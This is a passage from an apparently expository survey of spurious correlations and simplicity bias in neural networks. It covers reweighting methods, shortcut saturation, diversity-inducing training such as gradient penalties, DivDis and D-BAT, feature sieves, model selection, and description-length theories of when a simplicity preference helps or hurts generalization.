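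Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains one network normally, stopping early, and then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Yang and colleagues (2024) instead cluster the examples in each class by the network's outputs early in training, then sample the clusters more evenly.

These methods work best if the network learns the spurious feature before the core one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition for this in a linearized model,

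$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the majority share. Take $\alpha=0.95$, $\beta_s=2$ and $\beta_c=1$. The left side is 1.8, so the condition holds. Up to a common factor, the core feature adds 1 to the rate at which every margin grows at the start, while the spurious feature adds 1.8 for majority examples and subtracts 1.8 for minority ones. Majority margins therefore rise at a rate of 2.8 and minority margins fall at a rate of 0.8, which separates the groups by their loss.

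If the majority share is only 70%, the left side falls to 0.8 and the condition fails. Minority margins then rise too, at a rate of 0.2 compared with 1.8 for the majority. Selecting misclassified examples would miss much of the minority, though ranking examples by loss might still find it.

The memorization-guided method amplifies the shortcut in the first stage by weighting each example by $e^{-\ell/\tilde\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\tilde\ell$ is the median loss. It then freezes the first network and adds the logarithm of that network's predicted probabilities to the outputs of a second network. Suppose the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a majority image and 0.01 on a minority image, and the second network starts with outputs of zero. The minority image then has 99 times as much gradient weight as the majority image.

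The two stages score the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately, and the method uses these scores to select training examples. Training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds, with the loss and optimizer unchanged, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

Learning from Failure was the best method on Biased MNIST, but Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce its published results on CelebA. With the default $\gamma=0.7$, it reached 86% on blond men but did poorly on the other groups. Class imbalance may be the reason, because the easiest rule to learn early on CelebA is to label everyone "not blond". A method that upweights early errors would then favour blond images regardless of gender.

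Label errors can also cause these methods to upweight the wrong images. If 5% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, that would be about 240 images, as many as there are in the minority groups. The predictions of a first network that relies on the background would disagree with most of these wrong labels, and upweighting the images would train the second network to predict the wrong class.

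### When the shortcut saturates

Minority examples can also gain influence without reweighting. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers on sequences of five integers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if the network ever correctly classified all 2,048 examples in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

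| Training examples on which the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

In the larger network, a stronger spurious correlation made success more likely. Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. Once the shortcut fits the majority examples with almost no loss, they contribute little gradient, and most of the remaining gradient comes from minority examples. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the gradient from minority examples at the end of training was 16.8 times as large as that from majority examples.

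This account and gradient starvation describe the same change, although they seem to contradict each other. Let $q$ be the minority share. When a network makes the best use of the shortcut alone, each majority example has a gradient weight of $q$ and each minority example has a weight of $1-q$. As in the parity analysis, this starves the core feature by weakening its signal, to 36% of its original size at $q=0.1$. Because the majority examples are saturated, half of the remaining signal comes from the minority examples, which are only a tenth of the data.

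The one-layer networks fit this account closely. Their gradient ratio was 8.8 when the shortcut was right 90% of the time and 2.37 when it was right 70% of the time. The ratio of the two weights, $(1-q)/q$, predicts 9 and 2.33. The gradients from the two groups also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Minority examples have larger gradients but are fewer, so the two groups' total gradients roughly cancel. A minority example can therefore have nine times the influence of a majority example while the network keeps relying on the shortcut.

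Saturation alone doesn't explain why imbalance helped the two-layer networks, because the average signal for the core feature is weaker at 90% than at 50%. At 50%, the shortcut gave no information about the label, so the networks trained there failed for some reason other than relying on it. Parity may have been hard for them to learn.

The shortcut may have helped because the largest number is part of the sum. Learning whether that number is odd or even could be a first step towards learning the parity of the sum of all five, much like learning the easy terms of a staircase function first. Two further results fit this explanation. The task is easier with numbers below 11, and there the larger network succeeded in all ten runs even at 50%. In another task, the label was the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut was the first number's remainder. The larger network succeeded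 in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, 0% at 33% (chance), and 90% at 50%. The shortcut helped whether it was right more or less often than chance, as one would expect if it drew the network towards a useful part of the rule.

If this explanation is right, the finding may not extend to shortcuts that are separate from the object, such as a lake behind a duck, because learning the background need not help a network recognize the bird. Repeating the experiment with a shortcut unrelated to the five numbers, such as an extra symbol, would test this.

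Some successes were also temporary. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs of the larger network reached perfect accuracy, but 15 of them later returned to nearly following the shortcut. Depth didn't always help either. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, a one-layer network succeeded in half its runs, more often than any two-layer network.

### Where these methods fail

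If the training data contains no minority examples, reweighting can't increase their influence, and a larger learning rate can't produce confident mistakes on them. The examples the model gets wrong early in training are then only those that are difficult for other reasons. A penalty on the model's outputs limits its confidence in the shortcut, but in the linear example with colour and shape, it doesn't change the relative influence of the two features.

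When the network learns the spurious feature late, for example with $\beta_s=1$ and $\beta_c=2$, the left side of the condition can never exceed 1, so the condition fails at every majority share. Examples with a high loss early in training are then more likely to have unusual core features, such as those of a rare bird species. Giving these examples more weight might improve accuracy on rare birds, but the network could still come to rely on the background later.

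Correctly identifying minority examples may not be enough if the network can memorize them, as Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted wide networks appeared to do. Extra weight makes a network fit these examples sooner, but the network is likely to fit them by learning the core feature only if memorization is limited or the examples are more varied.

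## Training models to use different features

If the training data contains no counterexamples to the shortcut, a rule based on the shortcut fits it as well as one based on the core feature. Researchers have therefore tried to make training find both rules, either by training several models that must differ or by making one network use more features.

### Penalizing aligned gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers on the same data and add a penalty when two of them respond to the same changes in the input. The gradient of a classifier's output with respect to its input shows which parts of the input affect the prediction. For classifiers $g_i$ and $g_j$, the penalty at an input $h$ is

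$$\delta_{ij}(h)=\nabla g_i^*(h)\cdot\nabla g_j^*(h),$$

where $g^*$ is the score of the class that the classifier predicts. The input can be the image itself or the activations of a shared feature extractor. With $R$ for the ordinary training loss, the total loss is

$$\sum_i R(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}\sum_k\delta_{ij}(h_k),$$

where $k$ runs over the training examples.

Suppose a digit and a photograph each give a value of $+1$ or $-1$, and both values equal the label in training. One linear classifier uses only the digit, with weights $(1,0)$. Any other linear classifier with an output margin of 1 has weights that add up to 1, and its penalty is its weight on the digit. Reducing the penalty to zero moves all the weight to the photograph.

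Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four blocks: an MNIST digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block shows one of two classes, and in training every block indicates the label. Each of the four test sets randomizes all blocks but one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set. The top row shows networks trained on data in which only the block that isn't randomized in that test set predicts the label.

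| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predictive block | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 32 models, spectral decoupling | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| 8 models, gradient penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 models, gradient penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 models, gradient penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

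The ordinary models all relied on the digit, as did the models trained with spectral decoupling, the output penalty from the work on gradient starvation. Every collection trained with the gradient penalty contained models that used the other blocks. The training data and architecture were the same throughout, so a lack of data or capacity can't explain why the ordinary models ignored those blocks. This is good evidence that the digit's presence kept them from learning to use the other blocks.

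The penalty helped less with harder blocks. The best of 96 models closed 87% of the gap between chance and the attainable accuracy for house numbers, 79% for clothing and 63% for photographs.

Different gradients don't guarantee different features. A digit covers many pixels, so one model could use its left half and another its right half. Their gradients would have a dot product of zero, yet both models would fail when the digit is random. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) suspect a problem of this kind. When they tried the penalty with only two classifiers on pairs of digits, neither learned the harder digit well. Training many models may help partly because at least one of them is then more likely to use a new feature.

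On more natural images, the gains were small. The Biased Activity Recognition dataset (BAR) has photographs of six activities, each shown in one kind of place in training, such as climbing on rock, and in others at test time, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the gradient penalty and 64.9% without it. Penalties applied to each model separately, on its gradient or outputs, don't encourage diversity but reached 67.0%. On PACS, where the test images come in a style absent from training, such as sketches or cartoons, the best model averaged 84.2% with the gradient penalty and 82.9% without it.

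*DIVE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to graphs such as molecules. Each model selects which edges to use, and a penalty discourages the models from selecting the same ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts whether a molecule dissolves in water may rely on its rings, although the polar groups attached to them are what matter. The method has a similar loophole, since two models could rely on the same ring by selecting different edges of it.

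### Disagreeing on unlabelled data

Two methods from 2022 compare models' predictions instead of their gradients. They train models to fit the labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled examples, where the shortcut and the core feature don't always occur together.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose DivDis, which trains one network with several output heads. With $\hat y_i$ for the prediction of head $i$, the loss is

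$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on labelled data, and the others use only unlabelled data. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's, and is zero when the two are independent. The last term keeps a head from predicting the same class for every unlabelled example.

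Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}(h_2)+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)\big],$$

where $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ are the probabilities that the two networks give class $y$ on an unlabelled example. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the networks give different answers if each draws its answer independently from its own probabilities.

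Suppose again that a digit and a photograph predict the label, now with values of 0 or 1, and that the first network follows the digit with full confidence. An unlabelled image shows digit 1 with photograph 0. The second network's penalty is $-\log0.01\approx4.6$ if it also follows the digit, with 99% confidence, and about 0.01 if it follows the photograph with the same confidence. Both rules fit the training data, so the penalty makes training favour the photograph.

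Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if the unlabelled data contains only such mismatched images, the second network uses the photograph and ignores the digit. Their proof doesn't depend on which feature is simpler, so if the first network had used the photograph, the second would have used the digit.

### The choice of unlabelled data

DivDis and D-BAT need different unlabelled data. The table shows how a second model compares with a first model that follows the digit.

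| Unlabelled images | Second model follows | Agreement with first model | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mismatched | digit | 100% | 1 bit |
| All mismatched | photograph | 0% | 1 bit |
| Half mismatched | digit | 100% | 1 bit |
| Half mismatched | photograph | 50% | 0 bits |

When every image is mismatched, a second model that relies on the photograph makes exactly the opposite predictions from the first. Opposite predictions are as informative about each other as identical ones, so DivDis does not favor using the photograph. When half the images are mismatched, DivDis does favor it, but D-BAT then also rewards disagreement on the matched images, even though such disagreement contradicts the training labels.

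This seems to explain a dispute between the two groups. Lee and colleagues reject plain disagreement as a measure because a model and its opposite use the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues object to mutual information instead, and give an example in which it selects the wrong classifier. But they use only mismatched points, while the example they adapted from Lee and colleagues also has matched ones.

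*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) proves, for linear classifiers on points in a square, that which method finds the correct boundary depends on the share of unlabelled points that are mismatched, meaning that the shortcut and the label disagree. The horizontal position determines the label, and the vertical position is the shortcut. When all unlabelled points are mismatched, D-BAT finds the correct boundary, while a sequential version of DivDis finds a diagonal one that would classify 75% of evenly spread points correctly. When half are mismatched, this version of DivDis finds the correct boundary, and D-BAT finds the exact opposite of the shortcut rule.

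Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data didn't suit the method. The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA in which gender perfectly predicted hair colour in training. When half the images were mismatched instead of all of them, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while sequential DivDis's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%.

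In the two-feature example, a small $\alpha$ would protect D-BAT. With half the unlabelled images mismatched, the loss is lowest when the second network gives the correct label of a matched image a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha/2}.$$

This is above one half whenever $\alpha<2$, so the network still classifies these images correctly. Pagliardini and colleagues used values between $10^{-6}$ and 1. Benoit and colleagues used 5 in their main experiments, but tried other values and found that tuning $\alpha$ didn't make up for unsuitable data.

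### Results with and without a perfect shortcut

On MNIST-CIFAR images with random digits, DivDis scored over 75% and D-BAT 73.3%, compared with 50% for ordinary training. Both used unlabelled images of the same kind as the test images. When D-BAT's unlabelled images showed animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks, its accuracy fell to 58.0%. In a version of the task that used clothing instead of vehicles, a similar change reduced D-BAT's accuracy only from 94.8% to 89.0%.

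Lee and colleagues also removed the minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, so that the background perfectly predicted the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% for ordinary training, 47.1% for group DRO and 82.4% for DivDis. The gain shows that the network could learn to classify the birds, but it isn't specific evidence for simplicity bias. Making heads disagree would help in the same way whether the first head used the background because it was simpler, because it covered more of the image, or by chance.

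DivDis performed much worse on the original CelebA data, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. Lee and colleagues note that the heads won't learn different functions if only one function fits the training data. That may explain the low accuracy, because gender alone can't predict who is blond. The method sometimes fails even when the shortcut perfectly predicts the label in the training data. In a task where high cheekbones were the shortcut for recognizing wavy hair, worst-group accuracy was 67.1% with DivDis and 71.9% with ordinary training.

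DivDis gave a smaller gain on a naturally occurring shortcut. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain that doctors inserted to treat it, so a network can detect the drain instead of the condition. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.717 to 0.737. For patients with one, the AUC was about 0.90 with or without DivDis. Most of the gap remained, perhaps because the condition is hard to recognize without the drain or because the chosen head still used the drain.

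On Camelyon17, which tests whether a network can detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% using unlabelled images from that hospital. With unlabelled images from a different hospital, its accuracy was 88.8%, close to DivDis's 90.4% in a similar setting.

It is unclear whether disagreement caused D-BAT's gain, because the best value of $\alpha$ was $10^{-6}$, the smallest tried. At that value, an unlabelled image can push on the network's output at most a millionth as strongly as a badly misclassified training image. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute the small value to the similarity between the hospitals' images, which means too much disagreement would force the second network to make mistakes. The gain could also have come from batch normalization adapting to the new images as they passed through the network. Running D-BAT with $\alpha=0$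 would separate the two effects.

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with their own implementation of the gradient penalty on the four-block collages. The table shows the best accuracy (%) in each collection.

| Method | Image width | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 16 pixels | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 32 pixels | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
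| DivDis, 4 heads | 16 pixels | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 32 pixels | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

The gradient penalty stopped working on the larger images. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of inputs. That explanation is consistent with the loophole described earlier, because models have more ways to use the same digit differently when it has four times as many pixels. DivDis was less sensitive to image size, but it also used unlabelled collages in which the four blocks varied independently. Even with that advantage, it barely learned the photographs.

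### Erasing features from one network

A single network can also learn more features if training removes the ones it finds first. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that simple features become available in a network's early layers and then spread through the later ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the main network normally.
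2. At the same time, train a small auxiliary network to predict the label from an intermediate layer, without letting its gradients change the main network.
3. At regular intervals, freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the layers below it so that its prediction becomes uniform over the classes.

With $n$ classes and auxiliary probabilities $p_{\rm aux}$, the loss in the last step is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{c=1}^n\log p_{\rm aux}(c\mid x).$$

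For two classes, the loss is about 2.3 when the auxiliary network is 99% confident and 0.69 when it assigns each class a probability of 50%. The position and depth of the auxiliary network limit how complex a feature the method can find and erase.

On a two-class task with coloured digits, the sieve raised accuracy on randomly coloured images from 57.0% to 99.5%. It was much less successful on MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy with random digits rose only from 58.1% to 62.4% and accuracy with random photographs fell from 100% to 48.9%. The network had stopped relying on the digit but had learned little about the photograph, although other networks can learn the photographs well when no digit is present. Both features pass through the same early layers, so erasing one may have damaged the other.

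The sieve made the photograph's class easier to decode from the later layers. In the ordinary network, a linear decoder could partly recover the class from early layers but less well from later ones. This suggests that a network can begin to represent a complex feature and then discard it before the output.

Results on other image datasets were stronger, but the comparisons are uneven. On BAR, the sieve scored 65.8%, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training. But Teney and colleagues had averaged 62.0% with ordinary training, using a larger, tuned classifier. Much of the sieve's apparent gain may therefore come from a weak baseline.

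Tiwari and Shenoy also trained networks on ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet models often misclassify. The sieve raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.9% to 40.0%. It also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-9 images, from 90.8% to 97.8%, so it may have improved the network's features in general as well as reducing the network's reliance on texture.

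On CelebA, Tiwari and Shenoy's sieve raised accuracy from 52.5% to 88.0% on images that contradict the link between gender and hair colour. In the ordinary network, gender was easier to decode than hair colour, and the sieve reversed this. Tiwari and Shenoy didn't use gender labels in training, but they chose their settings by averaging validation accuracy over the groups, which requires those labels.

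### Changing the output layer or the training signal

*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, which proposed the feature replication hypothesis, changes how the output layer combines features. It adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the activations below the output layer from the output. For example, if the output depends only on colour, differences in shape among images of the same colour cannot be reconstructed from it, so the penalty encourages the output layer to use shape as well. The method first trains the output layer this way, then freezes it and fine-tunes the rest of the network. It can only strengthen features that the network already represents to some extent.

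In 2023, Bhavya Vasudeva, Kameron Shahabi and Vatsal Sharan proposed training a simple model $g$ first, then penalizing the main network $f$ for depending on it. Their penalty is the conditional mutual information

$$I\big(f(X);g(X)\mid Y\big).$$

Two accurate models must make related predictions, so the penalty is conditioned on the label $Y$ and counts only what they share beyond it, such as mistakes on the same images. If $g$ uses a background that indicates the correct class for 95% of images in each class, a network that copies $g$'s predictions has a penalty of about 0.29 bits, while one that always predicts the correct label has none. If the background always indicates the correct class, neither network's predicted classes add to the penalty, so only differences in confidence could separate the two.

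Rich feature construction, which Jianyu Zhang, David Lopez-Paz and Léon Bottou proposed in 2022, alternates between two kinds of training. Discovery rounds change the training objective so that the network can't succeed with the features it has already found. Synthesis rounds then train one network to reproduce the predictions from all the earlier rounds, so that it represents all their features. Starting from this network improved six other methods on Colored MNIST.

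### Choosing the right model

Even if one of the trained models uses the core feature, training doesn't identify which one. If the shortcut is perfect, a model that uses it and a model that uses the core feature have the same accuracy on the training data and on any validation data with the same correlation. Teney and colleagues point out that the BAR training images could teach a network to recognize places just as well as activities. Choosing the right model therefore requires additional information about which task is intended.

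DivDis can choose between its heads using a few labelled test images. It selects for labelling the images on which the heads disagree most. When two heads predict different classes in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right, and the label shows which. On MNIST-CIFAR, one such label was enough to choose the better head, while randomly chosen images required up to 32 labels.

Lee and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of random labels required. To choose the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

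$$\frac{2\,(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best two heads. For two heads 25 percentage points apart and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 140 labels, far more than the experiment needed.

On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA where the shortcut perfectly predicts the label in the training data, DivDis with 4 target labels did better than last-layer retraining with 128. DivDis had an advantage in this comparison because it also trained on unlabelled images from the target distribution.

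A person can sometimes choose between the heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues mapped the image regions that influenced each head on MNIST-CIFAR and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Anyone who knows that the photograph matters can choose the right head by looking at the maps for a single training image. This is harder when the features overlap, as an object's colour and shape do.

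With the feature sieve, the information about which feature to use comes from the choice of settings. Tiwari and Shenoy kept the training data the same but chose the settings using different validation sets. The network learned to use the digit's shape when they randomized the colour in the validation images, and its colour when they randomized the shape.

Researchers often report accuracies as if they already knew which of their trained models to choose. Teney et al. and Benoit et al., for example, report the model that does best on the test distribution, which shows what a perfect choice could achieve. Teney et al. also give some evidence that a choice made on one dataset can carry over to another. They selected a model on paintings from PACS and tested it on VLCS, where its AUC for detecting horses and people was 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the best ordinary model.

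### What diversity leaves to the network's preferences

Even a perfect choice of model can't help if none of the models uses the core feature, and Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone doesn't guarantee that any model will. Suppose four unlabelled images all have the true label 0. Three models could predict 0101, 0011 and 0110. Flipping every label in these predictions gives three more models, and a model that predicts 1111 is the seventh. Any two of the seven agree on at most half the images, so they are diverse by the usual standard, but none gets more than half the labels right. The general result allows $2n-1$ such models for $n$ images.

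In practice, two models are often enough, so training must favour useful alternatives over arbitrary ones. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as searching among the few simplest hypotheses instead of taking only the simplest, so on this view the method still depends on simplicity bias. The second network learns a simple rule that fits the labels and disagrees with the first, and it succeeds if that rule uses the core feature.

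This limits the evidence these methods provide about the cause of failures. They show that a network can ignore a core feature it is able to learn, and that using this feature can improve accuracy after a shift. But they don't test the effect of weakening the preference for simple functions. The gradient penalty comes closest to a controlled test of crowding out because it uses the same data as ordinary training, whereas DivDis and D-BAT add images in which the features no longer predict the same label.

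Architecture and pretraining also make a large difference. Benoit and colleagues tested both methods with several pretrained networks on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in different visual styles, and on Waterbirds with a perfect background shortcut. The best network scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than the second best, but a different network was best on each dataset, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which one it would be.

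Training more models didn't close this gap. On Waterbirds, the second-best network for D-BAT had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with two to five models. D-BAT trains its models in sequence, so none of the later models improved on the best of the first two. With DivDis, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%. If the first few rules a network tends to learn don't include the core feature, training more models may not help.

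In their most direct test of these preferences, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They also labelled the images in two other ways, one that a fully connected network learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 does. The training set contained only images on which both of these labellings agreed with the true labels, so a model could predict the true labels perfectly by learning either one. They trained both architectures with D-BAT, using two sets of unlabelled images.

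| Shortcut that is always wrong on the unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one the ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In each row, the other shortcut is right on half the unlabelled images. Each architecture did well only when its preferred shortcut was wrong on every unlabelled image, which is the condition D-BAT needs. The labelled training data was the same in all four cases, so the two architectures must have started from different shortcuts. Benoit and colleagues selected these shortcuts by how readily each architecture learns them, so the experiment shows that a network relies on the features it prefers, whether or not it prefers them because they are simple.

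## When a preference for simplicity improves generalization

Methods that diversify features still rely on a preference for simple rules, even though they steer training away from the simplest one. This preference improves generalization when the rule that holds on new data is simpler than the other rules that fit the training data, and harms it when that rule is more complex.

A preference for simplicity can both help and hurt generalization on the same dataset. Suppose fixed cameras photograph waterbirds and landbirds. A network could classify the images by the background, by the bird, or by recognizing each camera from its view and the marks on its lens and recalling which birds that camera usually records. The background rule is the simplest. The camera rule is the most complex, and it fails on images from a new camera. A preference for simplicity makes the network less likely to learn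 the camera rule instead of the bird, but more likely to learn the background rule instead.

### A window of dataset sizes

Marty and colleagues turn this into a prediction about how much training data a network should have. They start from the description length defined earlier, in which $L(p)$ is the number of bits for the predictor itself. Averaged over datasets of $N$ examples, and leaving out a constant, the cost of a predictor $p$ is

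$$L(p)+N\,D(p),$$

where $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that $p$ needs compared with the best possible predictor. An idealized learner picks the predictor with the lowest total. With little data, $L(p)$ dominates and the learner picks a simple rule. With more data, the cost per example dominates and the learner picks a more accurate rule, even a complex one.

Suppose that, for the bird photographs, the background rule requires 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per image, the bird rule 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per image, and the camera rule 5,000 bits plus 0.05 per image.

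| Training images | Background rule | Bird rule | Camera rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,100 | 5,050 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,000 | 5,500 |
| 100,000 | 50,100 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The bird rule becomes cheaper than the background rule at

$$N=\frac{1000-100}{0.5-0.1}=2{,}250,$$

and the camera rule becomes cheaper than the bird rule at $4000/0.05=80{,}000$. Between these sizes, the learner uses the bird. Below 2,250 images the simplicity bias does harm, and collecting more data helps. From 2,250 to 80,000 images the bias protects the network from the camera rule, and beyond that more data makes the network less robust.

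Such a window does not always exist. The background and camera rules have equal total description lengths at about 10,900 images, so if the bird rule took more than about 4,460 bits to describe, it would never have the shortest total. A perfect shortcut also rules out a window, because it adds no bits per example, so no amount of data gives a more complex rule a shorter total.

The window can also end at a smaller dataset size if the learner can combine features. Suppose a rule that uses both the bird and the background takes 1,100 bits plus 0.08 per image, because the background still helps when the bird is hard to see. Its total length falls below the bird rule's at 5,000 images instead of 80,000. Marty and colleagues exclude such combinations by considering only predictors that use separate sets of features, which they list as a limitation of their theory. In ordinary datasets, a simple,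 imperfect shortcut often adds information to an imperfect view of the object, so the window's upper limit may be much lower than in their examples.

### Testing the window on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on their version of Colored MNIST. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The images come from two environments with opposite colour codes: red means "at least 5" in one and "below 5" in the other. A column of pixels at the edge of each image can carry a watermark from a set of patterns specific to the environment. A model can't predict the label from the watermark alone, but it can use the watermark to identify the environment and so interpret the colour.

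In their test of the lower threshold, the digit always predicted the label and there was no watermark. One environment supplied 75% of the images, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time. In the test of the upper threshold, they made the two environments equally common, so colour was useless without the watermark, and flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a digit rule to 85% accuracy. A network that combined colour and watermark could be right every time, but only by memorizing 100 patterns.

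They estimated $L(p)$ by shuffling every feature except one and training networks on increasing amounts of the resulting data. The description length is the total amount by which the loss on upcoming examples exceeds the final loss, much like the measure Lovering and colleagues used for language models.

Small fully connected networks switched features at about the predicted dataset sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed transitions across all configurations. A noisier colour cue made the networks switch to the digit with less data. In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the networks learned the watermark. The networks shifted gradually between features, whereas the idealized learner switches all at once.

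This is good evidence that the amount of data affects which feature a network uses, and that measurements on separate features can predict the change. It is weaker evidence that networks minimize description length. A network trained on a few hundred images may recognize the digit less than 75% of the time, which makes colour the better predictor. A learner with no bias toward simplicity would also use colour until it got better at recognizing digits. To separate the explanations, one could record when a digit-only network becomes more accurate than a colour-only network and check whether this predicts the change as well as description length does.

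Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it shortens the description of the core feature. In the bird example, shortening the bird rule from 1,000 to 300 bits would lower the first threshold from 2,250 images to 500. But pretraining may also shorten the rule for recognizing cameras. If the bird rule still took 1,000 bits and the camera rule fell from 5,000 to 1,500, the upper threshold would drop from 80,000 images to 10,000.

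### What the guarantees cover

A standard theorem explains why preferring short rules works on data from the training distribution. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* states it, if the shortest rule that fits $n$ random examples has a description of $\ell$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate is at most

$$\frac{\ell\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a 1,000-bit rule, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the error rate is about 7%. The bound holds because at most $2^k$ rules have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer, so it is unlikely that any of them fits many examples by luck. It applies equally to a shortcut and to the intended rule, and it doesn't cover data from a different distribution.

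*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of why large networks generalize, questions how well theory supports a preference for simple models, even without distribution shift. Classical results connect generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models. Explanations of deep learning instead rely on a preference for simple individual models among the many that fit the data, and the paper finds no general theorem connecting an individual model's simplicity to generalization.

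The bound above depends on the length of one rule, but it holds for any coding scheme chosen before seeing the data, including one that gives short codes to functions most people would call complicated. It is therefore not a counterexample. The guarantee holds because there are few short codes. Explaining why a preference for smooth or linear functions works also requires assuming that such functions suit the data.

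The same analysis describes work by Bartlett and colleagues (2021) that splits a fitted function into a simple part, which predicts well, and a "spiky" part, which fits the remaining training examples and has little effect elsewhere. This is harmless when the remaining examples are noise. But in a dataset like Waterbirds, they may be the minority groups, and the spiky part could memorize them while the simple part predicts from the background.

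### Ruling out simpler rivals

Stronger guarantees are possible when the training data contradict every rule simpler than the correct one. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies a learner that is trained on every string of zeros and ones up to some length and returns the simplest rule that labels them all correctly. The paper examines how large that length must be for the rule to be correct on all longer strings too.

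A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time while moving among a fixed number of states. If the true automaton has $n$ states, a learner that picks the smallest automaton that fits its training data generalizes correctly once it has seen every string of length up to $2n-2$. The learner never returns an automaton with more than $n$ states, because the true one already fits. Any two automata of at most that size that behave differently disagree on some string of length $2n-2$ or less, so the training data rule out every wrong one. Deciding whether a binary string has an odd number of ones takes two states, so strings of up to two symbols are enough. With ten states, the learner needs all 524,287 binary strings of up to 18 symbols.

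Suppose the intended rule accepts any number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* points out that a rule listing these two strings fits the data and may be shorter than the intended rule, but it rejects 000111. The intended rule is a context-free grammar. Chen and colleagues prove that some finite training length is always enough for such a grammar, but that no algorithm can compute a bound on that length from the grammar's size. Even an ideal learner that knows how complex the true rule is may therefore be unable to tell whether its data are sufficient.

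These results also require complete data. A collection of photographs with no waterbirds on land lacks the examples that would rule out the background as a predictor of the label, and adding more photographs of the same kind doesn't supply them.

### Hiding the shortcut

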